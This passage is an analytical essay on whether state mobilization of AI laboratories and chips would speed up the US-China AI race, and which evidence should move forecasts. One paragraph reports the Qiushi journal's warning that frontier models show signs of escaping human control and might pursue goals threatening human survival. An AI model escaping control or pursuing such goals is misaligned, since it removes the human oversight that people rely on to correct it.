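The commission's proposal also relied on a belief about China. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's judgment that the United States and China are "neck and neck". That judgment is about critical technologies in general. In AI, the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to organize and protect such a project, starts from the belief that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that Chinese spies are inside them. Spying is a better-founded worry than military-civil fusion, because it doesn't depend on China's domestic policy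 succeeding. But it is an argument for better security, which doesn't require a faster program.

President Trump has recently said more about encouraging AI than about China's system. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he told the United Nations his government would encourage the technology rather than rein it in. A rival who hears this from the leading country has little reason to expect a pause.

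Chinese writers give a mixed picture of the United States. In a September 2026 essay, Zhou Li described Washington as abandoning its hands-off tradition and tightening national control of AI. He cited Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's discussions of having leading AI companies put about 5 percent of their shares into a government vehicle, and the government's promotion of Stargate, a $500 billion data center plan. The president announced Stargate at the White House, but its funding is mostly private. Counting it as state mobilization is much the same mistake as adding up the fundraising targets of Chinese guidance funds.

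*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, has not described the United States as a fused system. In July 2026 a commentary on its website criticized the American approach for leaving AI development to the market and paying too little attention to safety. In November its essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The website repeated the warning in a shorter article on November 27.

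The essay also blames unnamed countries for treating AI as a national security matter and repeatedly imposing export controls. It argues that this has reduced trust between the major powers and made it hard for them to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. So Beijing's public complaint is about being held back. Export controls give Chinese leaders a reason to develop their own chips and models even if they think American companies operate independently of the US government.

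It is hard to tell how much the *Qiushi* warning will change Chinese policy. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view and that it does not call for slowing down. The warning proposes starting with cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Still, leaders who believe AI could escape control have a reason for caution that leaders worried only about losing the race do not.

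The evidence that beliefs drive the current race is weaker than for the historical cases. Two years after the commission's proposal, the United States has not merged its laboratories, and its companies spend so much mainly because they expect to make money. Executives also have an interest in telling officials that China is close behind, because it is a useful argument against regulation. Beliefs have a clearer effect on policies that hurt the rival, such as export controls, than on programs to speed up progress at home. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* still worry that distrust could push both countries "off a cliff".

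Talks could weaken this mechanism. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed on September 26, 2026 to set up a formal dialogue on AI. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". China's short record of the meeting adds little, as jacquesthibs points out. An agreement that let each side see whether the other was concentrating its chips would do more than a general promise to be careful to prevent a race based on a mistake.

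### When AI does the research

One objection is that the evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research, so a government that bought more machines still had to find people to use them. Once AI does most of the research, chips will run the researchers as well as the experiments, and a laboratory with three times as many chips can run about three times as many AI researchers. Computing power would then be the scarcest input, and a state that could direct chips, electricity and building permits would control it.

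Pooling chips would also have a different effect once AI has sped up research. Suppose progress is already ten times as fast as it used to be. A one-time jump in training compute that once saved five and a half months would now save about half a month. But if research speed also rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, which is only an assumption, the same laboratory with 3.5 times as many chips would progress at nearly 19 times the old pace instead of ten. Over three months, it would gain about 26 extra months of progress at the old pace.

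A lead of a few months could then matter far more than it does now, which is what Aschenbrenner means when he calls such a lead "potentially decisive in military conflict". Tadepalli's argument about METR's findings gives the objection some support. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments probably contributed. If so, chips already limit the speed of research.

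Governments could act quickly by granting a permit or ordering a supplier to serve one buyer first, either of which can take effect in weeks. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly suggested that the Defense Production Act would let him force the company to hand over its technology. A government could wait until a laboratory had built the decisive system and then try to take it, without needing to be good at building AI itself.

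A late mobilization may not work this well. Large data centers take too long to build, so a government that acts in the last year can do little besides move chips that companies have already bought. Its own machines would add little. The largest of the nine supercomputers that the US Energy Department plans to build with technology companies will have 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to CSET (2025). Even if each chip were equivalent to three H100s, that system would have only a fifth of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

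A delay would set AI development back further. If each month brings ten months' worth of progress, a merger that stops work for one month loses ten months' worth. Officials would also have to recognize when to act, and the company involved might be the only one that knew how far its AI had come.

The objection therefore applies much more to the country that already has the chips. The United States could redirect millions of them, while China would have to concentrate a much smaller stock or steal the result. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher and perhaps the model itself. With fewer chips, China could run fewer copies, so theft would not make the two sides equal, but it might take away much of the leader's advantage.

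No study of defense research, firms or past crash programs covers a situation in which machines do the inventing, so the evidence can't settle how mobilization would affect progress then. A forecaster should give a late American mobilization a wider range of possible effects than an early one, including a small chance of a very large speed-up. This uncertainty is also a reason not to commit to a merger now. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a RAND paper that recommends the United States spend money now to keep its options open, including on ways to see who holds how much computing power. With that knowledge, the government could act late without merging the companies early.

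### What should move a forecast

Announcements should move a forecast very little. Washington renamed AI "super intelligence" in official documents in September 2026, and Chinese cities have announced funds that never invested anything. Neither changes how many chips a laboratory has. The following would be better evidence:

- A government moves rival companies' chips and staff into one project. For the United States, a forecaster could bring the date forward by the four to seven months that pooling saves, less any time when work stopped. A plan to do so should count for much less until the chips actually move.
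- Chinese authorities send most of the country's advanced chips to one laboratory or site. If this tripled the computing power of the leading Chinese laboratory and its effective compute was growing 15-fold a year, it would gain about five months, most of its usual lag. Huawei's newest system links up to 8,192 of its chips, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, so a national site on the scale of *AI 2027* would need hundreds of them.
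- A Chinese EUV lithography machine makes working chips well before 2028. This would raise the growth rate of Chinese computing power for years.
- Private investment collapses and a government keeps buying. The progress this preserved could be worth more than a merger.
- Leading researchers disappear from conferences, or laboratories that used to publish their models stop without a commercial reason. Flyorov noticed a similar silence, but companies also keep secrets to make money, so this should raise the odds of a hidden program only a little.
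- The gap on tests that developers have not seen changes by several months. A wider gap in 2027 would suggest that the new American limits on overseas computing power and distillation are working. A narrower one, without a matching rise in Chinese chips, would suggest better methods or successful copying, not a state program.
- METR or others measure AI's contribution to research again. A rise from 1.7 to 2.5 times the old pace would bring dates forward more than any merger of laboratories considered here, and a fall toward 1.1 would push them back.
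- Governments or companies agree to slow down and let others check that they have. Mowshowitz notes that either could lengthen the forecasts, and the AI Futures group makes its forecast conditional on this not happening.

If a government takes over the leading laboratory while AI is already speeding up research sharply, the best way to estimate the government's contribution would be to compare the pace of progress after the takeover with the pace in the months before it, using the same tests.
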